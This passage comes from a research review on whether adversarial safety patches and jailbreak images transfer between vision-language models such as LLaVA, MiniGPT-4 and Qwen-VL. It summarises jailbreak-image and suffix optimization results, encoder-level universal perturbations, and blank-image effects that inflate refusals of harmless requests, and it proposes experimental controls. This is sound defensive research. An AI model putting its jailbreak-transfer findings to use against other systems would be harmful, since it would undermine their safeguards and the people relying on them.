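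| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | Vicuna, from the first LLaMA (some versions use Flan-T5) | academic question sets, LLaVA's conversations |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | OpenCLIP | Qwen | Alibaba's own dialogues |
| Qwen2-VL | an encoder that started from Apple's DFN model | Qwen2 | Alibaba's own mixture |
| DeepSeek-VL | SigLIP and SAM | DeepSeek LLM | public and in-house sets |

Vicuna is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT, which is why Oh and colleagues can list LLaMA-2 as LLaVA-1.5's language model while other sources list Vicuna. All the encoders learned from images and captions except SAM, which Meta trained to outline objects. The exact overlap in their training data is unknown, partly because OpenAI never released the 400 million image-caption pairs it used for CLIP.

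MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have more in common with each other than with LLaVA-1.5. Their language models come from an earlier generation of the same family as LLaVA's. Both use EVA-CLIP as their encoder instead of CLIP, but EVA-CLIP's training began with learning to reproduce CLIP's vectors. The two models also share a Q-Former, a small network that condenses the encoder's output into a few vectors for the language model.

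This relationship makes the UniGuard results harder to explain by the encoder alone. With the optimized suffix, the patch helped MiniGPT-4 against unconstrained attacks but made almost no difference to InstructBLIP, although both models have the same type of encoder. Unlike MiniGPT-4's, InstructBLIP's Q-Former also reads the user's instruction, so an odd suffix could change which visual features reach the language model. InstructBLIP also shares several question sets and LLaVA's conversations with the source model. That overlap did not make the patch effective, but those data mostly teach a model to answer questions about pictures, not to refuse harmful requests.

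In the ESIII study, the real test of transfer is whether a defensive image trained on LLaVA or MiniGPT4-v2 works on Qwen-VL-Chat, or the reverse, because Qwen-VL-Chat has a different encoder and a language model from outside the LLaMA family. GPT-4o and Gemini cannot be placed on the ancestry tree because their developers have not disclosed their components. GPT-4o may still be related to LLaVA through data, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 generated much of the text used to tune Vicuna and LLaVA.

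The DAVSP experiment included one close relative of the source, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and two models with neither its encoder nor its language model. The reported rates on the three versions of MM-SafetyBench correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,480. It is therefore possible to add up the failures on those tests and on FigStep's 500 requests, with the safety prompt alone and with the border that Zhang and colleagues trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B:

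| Model | Parts in common with the source | Failures, prompt alone | Failures, prompt and border | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | all (source) | 718 | 124 | 83% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | encoder, language model family, tuning data | 28 | 8 | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none | 97 | 79 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | none | 404 | 390 | 3% |

As this explanation predicts, the border removed most of the remaining failures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a close relative of the source model, and few on the other models. This evidence is suggestive at best, because LLaVA-1.5-7B had only 28 failures to begin with and the three versions of MM-SafetyBench present the same requests in different forms. Even if the difference is real, LLaVA-1.5-7B shares so much with the source model that we cannot tell from this result which kind of sharing matters.

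### Changing the encoder and keeping the rest

A better test changes one component at a time. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that started from the same language model and went through the same training, but had different encoders. They compared the transfer of perturbations between four of them:

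- CLIP is LLaVA's usual encoder.
- FARE is CLIP after further training to resist adversarial images, with a constraint that keeps its vectors close to the original ones.
- AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G learned from adversarially altered web images and their captions, then from altered ImageNet photographs.

Malik and colleagues optimized perturbations on each version to spoil its answers, then applied them to all four. One task was to caption photographs from the COCO collection. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote (higher is better). These are the scores when each color value could change by up to 8/255:

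| Perturbation optimized on | CLIP version | FARE version | AdvXL-H version | AdvXL-G version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 126.49 | 117.94 | 108.43 | 110.40 |
| CLIP version | 1.95 | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE version | 44.90 | 19.13 | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| AdvXL-H version | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 | 95.12 |
| AdvXL-G version | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 |

Each perturbation did the most damage to the version it was made for. Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer is strong within the CLIP group and within the AdvXL group, and that it depends largely on the encoder and little on the shared language model.

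Sharing a language model and tuning data is not enough to make these image perturbations transfer. With one exception, no perturbation lowered another version's score by more than 18% from its clean score, even though all four versions started from the same Vicuna model and were tuned on the same LLaVA data.

The evidence for transfer within families is much weaker. The exception is the perturbation from FARE, which reduced the CLIP version's score by 65%, although the perturbation from CLIP reduced the FARE version's score by only 3%. The perturbation from each AdvXL version reduced the other's score by about 14%. The same two perturbations reduced FARE's score at least as much (15% and 18%) and CLIP's only slightly less (10% and 12%).

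Malik and colleagues also tested the models on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The two AdvXL versions lost 5.6 and 5.8 points under each other's perturbations, while CLIP and FARE lost 2.2 to 4.7 points under the same perturbations. Transfer was stronger within the AdvXL family, but a difference of a point or two means little on 500 questions.

Three of the four encoders were trained to resist perturbations, which complicates the comparison. CLIP's perturbation may have failed on FARE because FARE resists small changes in general, not because the two encoders respond to different patterns. Results on the unprotected CLIP encoder are more informative. FARE's perturbation cut CLIP's score by 65%, while the AdvXL perturbations cut it by 10% to 12%. FARE descends directly from CLIP, so this result is consistent with ancestry playing a role.

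It also fits the second explanation, because FARE was trained to keep its representations close to CLIP's. But a looser similarity was not enough for perturbations to transfer. Malik and colleagues found that a single linear map could turn the AdvXL encoders' vectors into ones that worked well with CLIP's text labels, even for categories the map had not been trained to recognize. Yet perturbations made for the AdvXL versions did little harm to the CLIP version.

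A perturbation can transfer between models that share a vision encoder even when their language models differ. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a method for creating a universal perturbation using only the encoder, without any text. The method changes the value vectors in the encoder's middle layers, which carry the information that attention passes on. The perturbation disrupted several models with the same encoder, including models with different language models.

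That attack only had to disrupt the answer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that had to produce a harmful answer, and found that matching encoders did not improve transfer across more than 40 models. The two results are compatible if a shared encoder passes on the same $\Delta Z$ but different language models respond to it differently. A safety perturbation is closer to a jailbreak, since it also has to produce a particular kind of answer.

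Some models have more than one encoder, and a perturbation might transfer to such a model even if it shares only one of them with the source. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both CLIP and AdvXL-G, which is more resistant to attack, and attacked the combined model directly. Its caption score fell to 10.88, close to the 8.36 with CLIP alone and far below the 75.58 with AdvXL-G alone. The undamaged features from AdvXL-G did not compensate for the damaged ones from CLIP. However, this experiment did not test transfer.

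### How much overlap in training data matters

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of shared data in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* by keeping the architecture fixed and varying how many training examples two image classifiers had in common. They trained a source and a target network, each on half of an image collection. The two halves shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their images within the classes that both networks learned. The total amount of data stayed the same, so a network never did better merely because it had seen more images. Richards and colleagues also varied the number of shared classes and averaged five runs for each combination.

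They measured an attack's success by how far it lowered the target's accuracy. The last column gives the correlation between the percentage of shared data and that success:

| Image collection | Classes in the collection | Passes through the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 200 | 0.82 |

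Shared training data was associated with much more successful transfer on two datasets, slightly more on a third and less on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this pattern. The two datasets with strong correlations had more classes, and the networks trained on them for much longer. Longer training gives a network more opportunity to memorize individual pictures, and two networks that memorize the same pictures could acquire the same weaknesses. The experiment cannot test this idea because the number of classes and the length of training changed together.

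When Richards and colleagues used a different attack, more shared data consistently led to more transfer on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. At each step, they hid a random selection of the source network's classes and averaged the perturbations over many such selections, which prevented the attack from relying on a class that the target might not have. How much data overlap affects transfer therefore depends partly on how the attacker optimizes the perturbation, and the same could be true of safety patches.

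Results for medical images are similarly mixed. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) compared classifiers for eye images, X-ray images and tissue samples. When source and target had the same architecture, training them on different subsets of the data made attacks much less successful in all three fields. When the architectures differed, training on different subsets substantially reduced transfer only for eye images. The effects of differences in architecture and data evidently do not simply add up.

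The same study tested a form of shared ancestry by starting networks from pre-trained weights instead of random ones. Attacks then transferred better for eye and X-ray images. For tissue samples, pre-training reduced transfer when the networks had plenty of training data and increased it when they had little. A common starting point often increases transfer, but a lot of later training may weaken this effect.

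Transfer is also possible without shared training images. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) used classifiers trained on separate parts of ImageNet, with no classes in common. In one test, the attack altered pictures so that the source model's features for them resembled those for trains, a class the target models had not been trained on. The six target models labeled an average of 44.8% of the altered pictures "large vehicle". When the attack used boats instead of trains, they gave that label to only 6.3%. The source and target models had learned related visual features from different pictures, and the attack transferred better between more closely related categories.

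At the other extreme, sharing everything except the random starting weights does not guarantee transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested adversarial examples from a source network on 100 targets with the same design, training method and training pictures of handwritten digits. Examples made from a few original pictures fooled many targets, but those made from most pictures rarely transferred. The choice of picture mattered much more than the choice of wrong label, so an average transfer rate can hide large differences between inputs. These differences matter for a universal patch, which has to work on nearly every picture.

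The content of the shared data also matters, because sharing data helps an attack transfer only if the models learn the same things from it. Tramèr and colleagues started with two models that reached over 98% accuracy on the same data, where more than 60% of attacks of a certain size transferred. They then altered the training data so that the two models would pick up different signals from the same pictures. Both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones, and fooling both at once required adding the two perturbations together.

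These experiments all used classifiers, most of them small, while the encoders in multimodal models learn from hundreds of millions of images or more. No published study appears to have varied how much training data two such encoders share and then tested a safety patch.

### Why shared data is hard to separate from the other explanations

Shared parts can be an alternative to the first two explanations, but shared training data is mostly a cause of what those explanations describe. Models that learn from the same pictures can pick up the same fragile patterns, as the first explanation requires. They also see the same things occur together, which can lead them to arrange their representations alike, as the second requires. All three explanations therefore predict that patches transfer better between models with similar training data.

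*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) compares classifiers that recognize activities from body-worn sensors and finds that attacks transfer poorly between models trained on different datasets. It attributes this to the models learning different non-robust features. That may be correct, but different datasets would also lead to different representations, and poor transfer alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

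The distillation experiments of Angell and colleagues also do not show whether jailbreaks transferred better because of similar representations or shared data. Training the student on a teacher's answers made its representations more like the teacher's, but it also gave the two models data in common. Many commercial developers do something similar when they tune their models on text from a competitor's model.

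Researchers can separate the explanations only by changing one cause while holding the others fixed. To test the role of training data, they could train several encoders with the same architecture on datasets that overlap to different degrees, and measure the similarity of the representations and the patch gain. If the gain rose with similarity even among pairs with equal overlap, representations would be the more direct cause. If overlap still predicted the gain among equally similar pairs, the models would have to share something that the similarity measure does not capture, such as fragile patterns.

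Testing the role of parts would be easier, because researchers can assemble the models from existing components, as Malik and colleagues did. They could train one safety perturbation on an ordinary LLaVA and apply it to two sets of new models. The first set would keep CLIP but use other language models, and the second would keep Vicuna but use other encoders. All would need the same tuning data, a safety sentence that leaves plenty of failures to prevent, and a control with random pixels. If the perturbation worked only on the first set, the encoder would explain most of its transfer. If it failed on both, it would need both the original encoder and the original language model, and its success on LLaVA would be little evidence that it works on unrelated models.

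## Fourth explanation: the patch is read as an instruction or merely disturbs the input

The first three explanations assume that something learned on the source model also works on the target. Much of the reported transfer may have simpler causes. Most patches include a sentence instructing the model to be safe, which any instruction-tuned model can follow. The image part of the patch changes the picture, which can disrupt an attack image that depends on precise pixel values. Some models also refuse more often merely because a request includes an image. If these effects account for all of the improvement on a target model, shared features, representations or parts are not needed to explain it.

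### A sentence that any model can follow

AdaShield-S, the safety prompt in the DAVSP experiments, needs no source model because Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote it by hand for *AdaShield*. It tells the model to check the image for text or objects that suggest harm, consider the image and the request together, and answer "I am sorry" if the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous. Otherwise, the model should carry out the request.

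The prompt lowered attack success on FigStep's typed requests in all three models tested, from 70% to 26% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 85% to zero on CogVLM and from 96% to zero on MiniGPT-v2. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), an independent comparison of attacks and defenses, tested the same prompt on six models, including InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and two sizes of MiniGPT-4. Average attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 22.2% to 3.5%. By comparison, the DAVSP border never added more than 3 points on a target model in FigStep.

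Much of the prompt's effect depends on the exact refusal wording it gives the model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the "I am sorry" instruction with a general direction not to engage, attack success on FigStep rose from 26% to 62% on LLaVA and from zero to 81% on CogVLM. They mainly measured attack success by searching the answers for phrases such as "I am sorry", which favors prompts that ask for those words. When Guo and colleagues told models to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry", InternVL-2 scored on this kind of measure as if it had a good defense. But when Wang and colleagues had a GPT model recheck the answers, the prompt still reduced attack success on LLaVA from 87% to 36%, so the wording of the refusals cannot explain the whole improvement.

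That result conflicts with the DAVSP study, in which the same prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's resist rate on FigStep by only 1.2 points. The two groups used different judges and may have inserted the prompt differently. The conflict matters because the border added 40 points on the source model, and it could have added at most 36 if the prompt had left only 36% of attacks successful.

A prompt can also appear to transfer by making a model useless. AdaShield-S stopped every attack on MiniGPT-v2 but cut its MM-Vet score for ordinary questions from 14.8 to 1.4. LLaVA lost only 1.6 points and CogVLM 4.1. Removing the prompt's final instruction to carry out safe requests lowered CogVLM's score from 45.9 to 14.3. Models also differ in the rules they need. In *SHIELD* (2025), adding an explicit instruction to block, reframe or forward a request helped LLaVA-1.5 greatly but LLaMA-3.2-Vision only slightly.

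Even plain English can contain a part that suits one model better than another. Wang and colleagues built a second version of AdaShield in which a language model rewrites the prompt whenever the protected model gives a harmful answer. The system stores the successful prompts and later retrieves the one whose original request is most similar to the new request. They then swapped the stored prompts between CogVLM and LLaVA. The table gives attack success in percent:

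| Protected model and test | Handwritten prompt | Prompts refined on the other model | Prompts refined on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM, MM-SafetyBench | 16.07 | 7.33 | 1.37 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, MM-SafetyBench | 24.43 | 22.26 | 15.22 |
| CogVLM, FigStep | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, FigStep | 26.05 | 25.43 | 10.47 |

On MM-SafetyBench, prompts refined for LLaVA gave CogVLM more than half of the benefit of refinement, while prompts refined for CogVLM gave LLaVA about a quarter. On FigStep, CogVLM's prompts gave LLaVA almost none. The handwritten instruction provided most of the protection on both models, and the refinements transferred only in part.

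### Whether an image can carry an instruction

A model can read words in an image, and those words can affect whether it refuses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten models a neutral request to list the steps of an activity shown in an image. InternVL3.5-8B refused 58% of the time when the image depicted something harmful, and 89% of the time when the harmful request was written in the image. They conclude that the model decodes the words, which then activate the same refusal mechanism as typed text. A border with a legible safety rule could presumably work the same way, without optimization, on any model that reads text in images well.

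Learned noise does not seem to contain readable text. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) amplified the noise from its attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B tenfold and found that it was spread fairly evenly across the image. Safety perturbations could look different, but they come from similar optimization.

The ESIII image is the most likely to carry a message, because Hao and colleagues trained it until the source model "described" it with safety sentences. It also seems to depend on explicit commands, as AdaShield-S does. Without them, the new image and text together protected LLaVA less well than the original image did alone, so the new image was probably weaker. This suggests that the image behaves somewhat like a written instruction on the source model.

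One could test whether the message transfers to another model by asking Qwen-VL-Chat to describe the image trained on LLaVA. If the description contained safety sentences, the message would have transferred, but this would not support the deflationary view. Any model that reads English can follow a visible sentence, but a message that looks like static to people can reach a second model only if both models process static in similar ways. We would then need the first three explanations again to account for that similarity.

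### Breaking a delicate attack

An adversarial image works through many small pixel values that act together, so changes unrelated to safety can weaken it. Blurring is a simple example. Oh and colleagues compared UniGuard with a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of a three-by-three block. Suppose the attack noise alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ like the squares of a chessboard. Each block then contains five values of one sign and four of the other, so the blur shrinks the noise to

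$$\frac{5\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon}{9} = \frac{\varepsilon}{9}.$$

The larger shapes in the photograph hardly change.

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this fragility on 300 successful attacks against LLaVA-1.5-13B. Each attack was a small square of optimized pixels placed on a picture. When they set enough of the square's pixels to zero at random, attack success fell to about 5%. They also tried to optimize attacks to survive this masking, but these rarely succeeded. Their full defense masks random pixels in several copies of the whole image and takes the majority answer. It kept attack success at 5% or below on both LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, although they did not fit the masks to either model.

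UniGuard's learned noise may do little more than this on its source model. Oh and colleagues tested it against blurring, heavy compression and a cleaning method that adds noise and removes it again with an image generator. They also tested SmoothLLM, which leaves the image alone and makes random changes to several copies of the text. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for attack images with unrestricted pixel values:

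| Defense | LLaVA-1.5 (source) | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.61 | 37.20 | 59.80 |
| Blurring | 39.03 | 38.92 | 69.31 |
| Compression | 37.70 | 35.21 | 69.22 |
| Cleaning with an image generator | 40.42 | 41.32 | 68.31 |
| Random changes to the text | 77.86 | 28.78 | 59.26 |
| Learned noise alone, largest size | 38.78 | not reported | not reported |
| Learned noise and optimized suffix | 25.17 | 24.98 | 59.35 |
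| Learned noise and handwritten sentence | 25.69 | 25.88 | 43.79 |

On LLaVA, the largest learned noise did about as well as blurring or compression. At half that size, it did worse than both. The full patch beat blurring by about 13 points, but it also contained text, and Oh and colleagues did not test blurring with the same text, as a fair comparison would require. Equal success rates do not prove that the noise and the blur work in the same way.

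Something other than a generic disturbance of the image must have contributed to the patch's effect, because blurring also disturbs the image and gave the target models little or no protection. Blurring made almost no difference to attack success on MiniGPT-4 and raised it by almost 10 points on InstructBLIP, whereas the full patch protected MiniGPT-4 with either text. Against attacks with limited pixel changes, blurring did slightly better, lowering success by 5 points on MiniGPT-4 and 3 on InstructBLIP, but the full patch lowered it by 16 to 21 points on MiniGPT-4.

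That contribution could still have come from the text. On MiniGPT-4, random changes to the text alone lowered attack success by 8 points, about two thirds of the full patch's reduction. Against the limited attacks on InstructBLIP, these random changes lowered attack success to 49.72%, while the learned noise and optimized suffix lowered it to 52.34%. Many of the two models' harmful answers may have been responses to the offensive text prompts. If so, the attack image had little effect for a blur to remove. Oh and colleagues include a random perturbation among the defenses in a chart for the two models, but their tables give no rates for it.

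Disturbance is a poor explanation when the attack consists of readable words. *FigStep* (2023), which introduced the test of that name, added random noise to its typed requests. Attack success fell only from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM, and stayed at 92% on LLaVA. But in the DAVSP study, ESIII's noise greatly improved LLaVA-1.5-13B's result on FigStep, while UniGuard's noise hardly changed it. Disturbance could therefore explain most of what UniGuard's noise does, but it probably cannot explain ESIII's effect on a source model.

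Zhang and colleagues compared the DAVSP border with random pixels. They optimized adversarial images for 100 requests from MM-SafetyBench, then placed either the trained border or a border of random values around each image, with the same safety prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B, the source model, resisted 93% of the requests with the trained border and 81% with the random one. If the two runs were independent samples, the 12-point difference would be about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained pattern therefore adds some protection on the source model. Without a result for the safety prompt alone on these images, we cannot tell how much the random border contributed to the 81%. The test also doesn't show whether the trained pattern matters for transfer, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on the source model.

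### How attaching any image changes refusals

A patch's effect might also come partly from a model's general reaction to images. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by sending 472 harmful requests with no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph or a harmful picture, among other conditions. For most of the ten models, the image made little difference to refusals. Qwen3-VL-2B was an exception, refusing 85.6% of the requests without an image, 95.6% with a blank one and 99.3% with a harmless photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused less often with images: 90.7% without one, 85.2% with a blank one and 76.9% with a harmful one. The researchers had chosen requests that models usually refuse as text, so there was little room for images to increase refusals.

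They also found between 48 and 130 neurons in each model that help produce refusals of harmful text. When they held these neurons at their average activity for safe requests, refusals of direct harmful requests fell by 43 points on average. Refusals also fell by 20 points on average when the harm was only in the picture. Doing the same with the few neurons they had found for harmful images changed refusals by only about 1 point. In some models, however, the text neurons seemed to control the stock phrases of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The results suggest that text controls most refusals, and that a safety perturbation would have to influence the same mechanism through the image.

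Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found a much larger effect of images on harmless requests. They sent the same text with and without a blank white image to four commercial models. Some requests were plainly neutral, and others were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects, such as privacy or violence. They also measured attack success on a matching set of harmful requests. All figures are percentages, without and then with the blank image:

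| Model | Refusals of neutral requests | Refusals of sensitive but harmless requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

With a blank image attached, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored as perfectly safe on this test by the usual measure, even though the image was not a safety patch. A defender who attached a trained image to text requests could see the same improvement and attribute it to the training.

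Input length does not explain the effect. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, refused 54% of sensitive but harmless requests with nothing added. The largest blank image, about 2,300 tokens, raised this to 86%, while harmless filler text of the same length left it at 54%. A company's external safety filter cannot be the whole explanation either, because the researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B themselves without one. On the three commercial models that showed the increase, telling the model to ignore the image reduced it by only 6 to 12 points.

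The blank image barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate, but text mentioning an attachment raised it substantially. With no image attached, the rate rose from 14% to 24% when a system message told the model to respond to the text, and to 40% when the message also mentioned an attached file. Changing "file" to "image" made little difference. A written sentence can therefore increase refusals even if it contains no safety rule, which is another reason to test a patch's text separately.

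The published patch studies mostly tested requests that already included an image, so the presence of an image cannot explain their gains. But patches also change an image's appearance, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that irrelevant features of an image can affect refusal rates. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusal rates differed by 22 points between a black and a white image of the same size. Adding content to a blank image raised refusals by 30 points on that model and 28 on Claude, but by only 1 on GPT-4o mini. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the refusal rate was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one.

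These reactions make some models less safe. A blank image raised attack success on Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 39 points. In Qwen models, it raised refusals of sensitive but harmless requests by 8 and 1 points in the two older generations tested and by 28 points in the newest. A general reaction to images may therefore matter more when researchers test patches on recent models than it did in the original experiments. Such reactions would make a patch appear to transfer to some models and backfire on others, even if its learned pattern had no effect on any of them.

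### Controls for a claim of transfer

To show that a learned pattern transfers, researchers need to run several controls on the target model, with the same requests and the same judge:

- **Text only.** The target receives the original image and the patch's exact text.
- **Random noise of equal size.** The target receives the same text and random pixel values within the same limits and in the same places. Shuffling the learned values is a useful variant, because it keeps their sizes but destroys the pattern. Several random versions would show how much the result varies by chance.
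- **A blank image.** If the request has no image of its own, the target receives the text and an untrained image. For a border, the equivalent is a plain frame of the same width, since any frame shrinks the picture.
- **A patch trained for an unrelated goal.** The researchers use the same optimization but train the source model to do something harmless, such as call every picture a beach. The result replaces the learned safety pattern, and the text stays the same.

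The patch trained for an unrelated goal is necessary because optimized noise usually disturbs a model far more than random noise does, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for image classifiers. A safety perturbation could cause more refusals than random noise in a target model merely because it confuses the model more. If a perturbation trained to make the source model detect beaches caused just as many refusals, the safety objective would not explain the effect.

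The color of the blank image may also need checking. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared black, white, gray and noise images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered between 72.6% and 74.6% of questions with each. Any of them would work as a blank image for that model, but researchers cannot assume this for other models, given the 22-point difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

For requests that already have an image, these controls divide the total improvement into parts. Let $R$ be the resist rate, and suppose every condition except "none" includes the patch's text. Then

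$$R_{\text{patch}} - R_{\text{none}} = (R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{none}}) + (R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{text}}) + (R_{\text{unrelated}} - R_{\text{random}}) + (R_{\text{patch}} - R_{\text{unrelated}}).$$

From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side measure the effects of the text, simple disturbance, the extra disturbance from optimized noise, and the learned safety pattern. When the DAVSP border was moved to DeepSeek-VL, the text contributed 9.4 points on FigStep and the other three terms together contributed 3.0. The published results do not show how much each of those three contributed.

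All these conditions also need testing on sensitive but harmless requests. In the blank-image experiments, three of the four commercial models answered neutral requests almost as often as before, even when refusals of sensitive requests rose by as much as 51 points. General tests such as MM-Vet could therefore miss most of the over-refusal that a patch causes.

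## Why text crosses between models more easily than images

Researchers have tested jailbreaks on far more models than they have safety patches. Text optimized to jailbreak one language model often works on others, including commercial ones, while images optimized to do so rarely transfer. This contrast helps distinguish between the explanations for transfer. If shared fragile patterns or similar representations were enough, an image optimized on one capable model should affect many others. If shared parts were enough, the image should at least affect models with the same vision encoder. The view that text causes most of the transfer fits the contrast best, but it does not explain why images fail.

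### Jailbreak images on more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest test. Most of their models came from Prismatic, a collection that combines a few encoders and language models in many ways, and they trained 18 new ones. For each of 30 models, they optimized a single image to make the model answer many kinds of harmful requests. The language model Claude 3 Opus then rated how much each answer helped with the harmful request. This report gives those ratings as scores from 0 to 100.

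Every image worked on its source model after fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on other models. This held whether or not the source and target had the same encoder or the same language model, and whichever starting picture or set of harmful requests the researchers used.

Optimizing on several models at once often improves transfer between classifiers, so Schaeffer and colleagues also optimized images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and the researchers suspect that images offer the optimization too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about $10^{104}$ forms, while an image 512 pixels square can take about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$.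 With so many possible images, the optimization may always find one that jailbreaks the chosen models without using anything that other models respond to. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because perturbations for image classifiers also have a great deal of freedom, yet they often transfer.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found a similar contrast with Chameleon, an early-fusion model that learned from image and text tokens together. They optimized six images and three text suffixes on the version with seven billion weights, then tried them on two other models with 80 harmful requests. These are the attack success rates in percent:

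| Optimized on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Images (all six) | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Text suffixes (range of three) | 2.5 to 6.3 | 7.5 to 41.3 |

On LLaVA-1.6, each image produced one more harmful answer than no attack, while the best suffix produced 26 more. But the suffixes were unreliable, and one produced slightly fewer harmful answers than no attack. Chameleon-30B is a less informative target because it refused almost everything, even with the suffixes. The images were also at a disadvantage because Rando and colleagues optimized them on a modified version of the source model. In a related test, one of their two kinds of image stopped working on the source model when they restored the ordinary version.

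Some earlier studies had reported that jailbreak images transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues examined one of these, by Niu and colleagues (2024), and found several possible reasons why its results differed from theirs. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, even if it was nonsense. They did not report how often the target models answered harmful requests without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the published example requests with no image, its answer was almost identical to the one presented as evidence of transfer. Many of the reported differences were about 5 points, but Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates vary by 10 points from random sampling alone.

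### Transfer between nearly identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which images would transfer. They used four Prismatic models that started from the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random projector weights. The first was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the others on the same data plus one or two other datasets. An image optimized on the first model raised the harmfulness score on the other three from about 15 to between 40 and 60, compared with about 87.5 on the first model.

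Images also transferred to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training. The source model had made one pass through its training data. The image still had some effect after another quarter or half of a pass. After three passes in total, the score was about 40, not far above the score of about 30 without an attack.

A seemingly minor difference in training prevented transfer. Developers can train the projector and the language model together from the start, or train the projector alone first and then train both. An image optimized on a model trained the first way had no effect on a model trained the second way, although both models started from identical weights. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that training the projector alone first amounts to giving it a different starting point for the joint training. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on how the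 projector passes an image to the language model.

Their last experiment used nine of these closely related models. For each model in turn, they optimized an image on the other eight and tested it on the one left out. The scores came close to the maximum for every target except the model with the separate projector stage, which again showed no transfer. An image can work on a model it was not optimized on, but the attacker needs several models that closely resemble the target.

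By this standard, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B are only distantly related. They use the same encoder and tuning data, but their projectors were trained separately and their language models differ in size. This is another reason to be cautious about the few failures that the DAVSP border seemed to prevent on the smaller model.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation for the contrast between text and images. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal activations usually cannot, because two models can compute the same function but store the intermediate results differently.

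Their proof uses a simple network that first turns an input $x$ into an activation vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers, then computes its output with a vector of weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network stores the same information in rotated form. If $Q$ is a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, the second network has activations $Q^\top\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$. As in the rotated networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the rotations cancel, and the output is the same for every input:

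$$f'(x) = (Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^\top \phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

An attacker who changes the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$ therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $d$ directly to the activations of both networks. The outputs change by

$$\Delta f = w \cdot d, \qquad \Delta f' = (Q^\top w) \cdot d = w \cdot (Qd),$$

which are generally different. Take a network that stores the numbers (2, 5) and outputs the first, and another that stores them as (5, 2) and outputs the second. Both output 2. Adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's output to 3, but the second network still outputs 2.

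For a given length, the change that raises the first network's output most points along $w$. The fraction of its effect that carries over to the second network is

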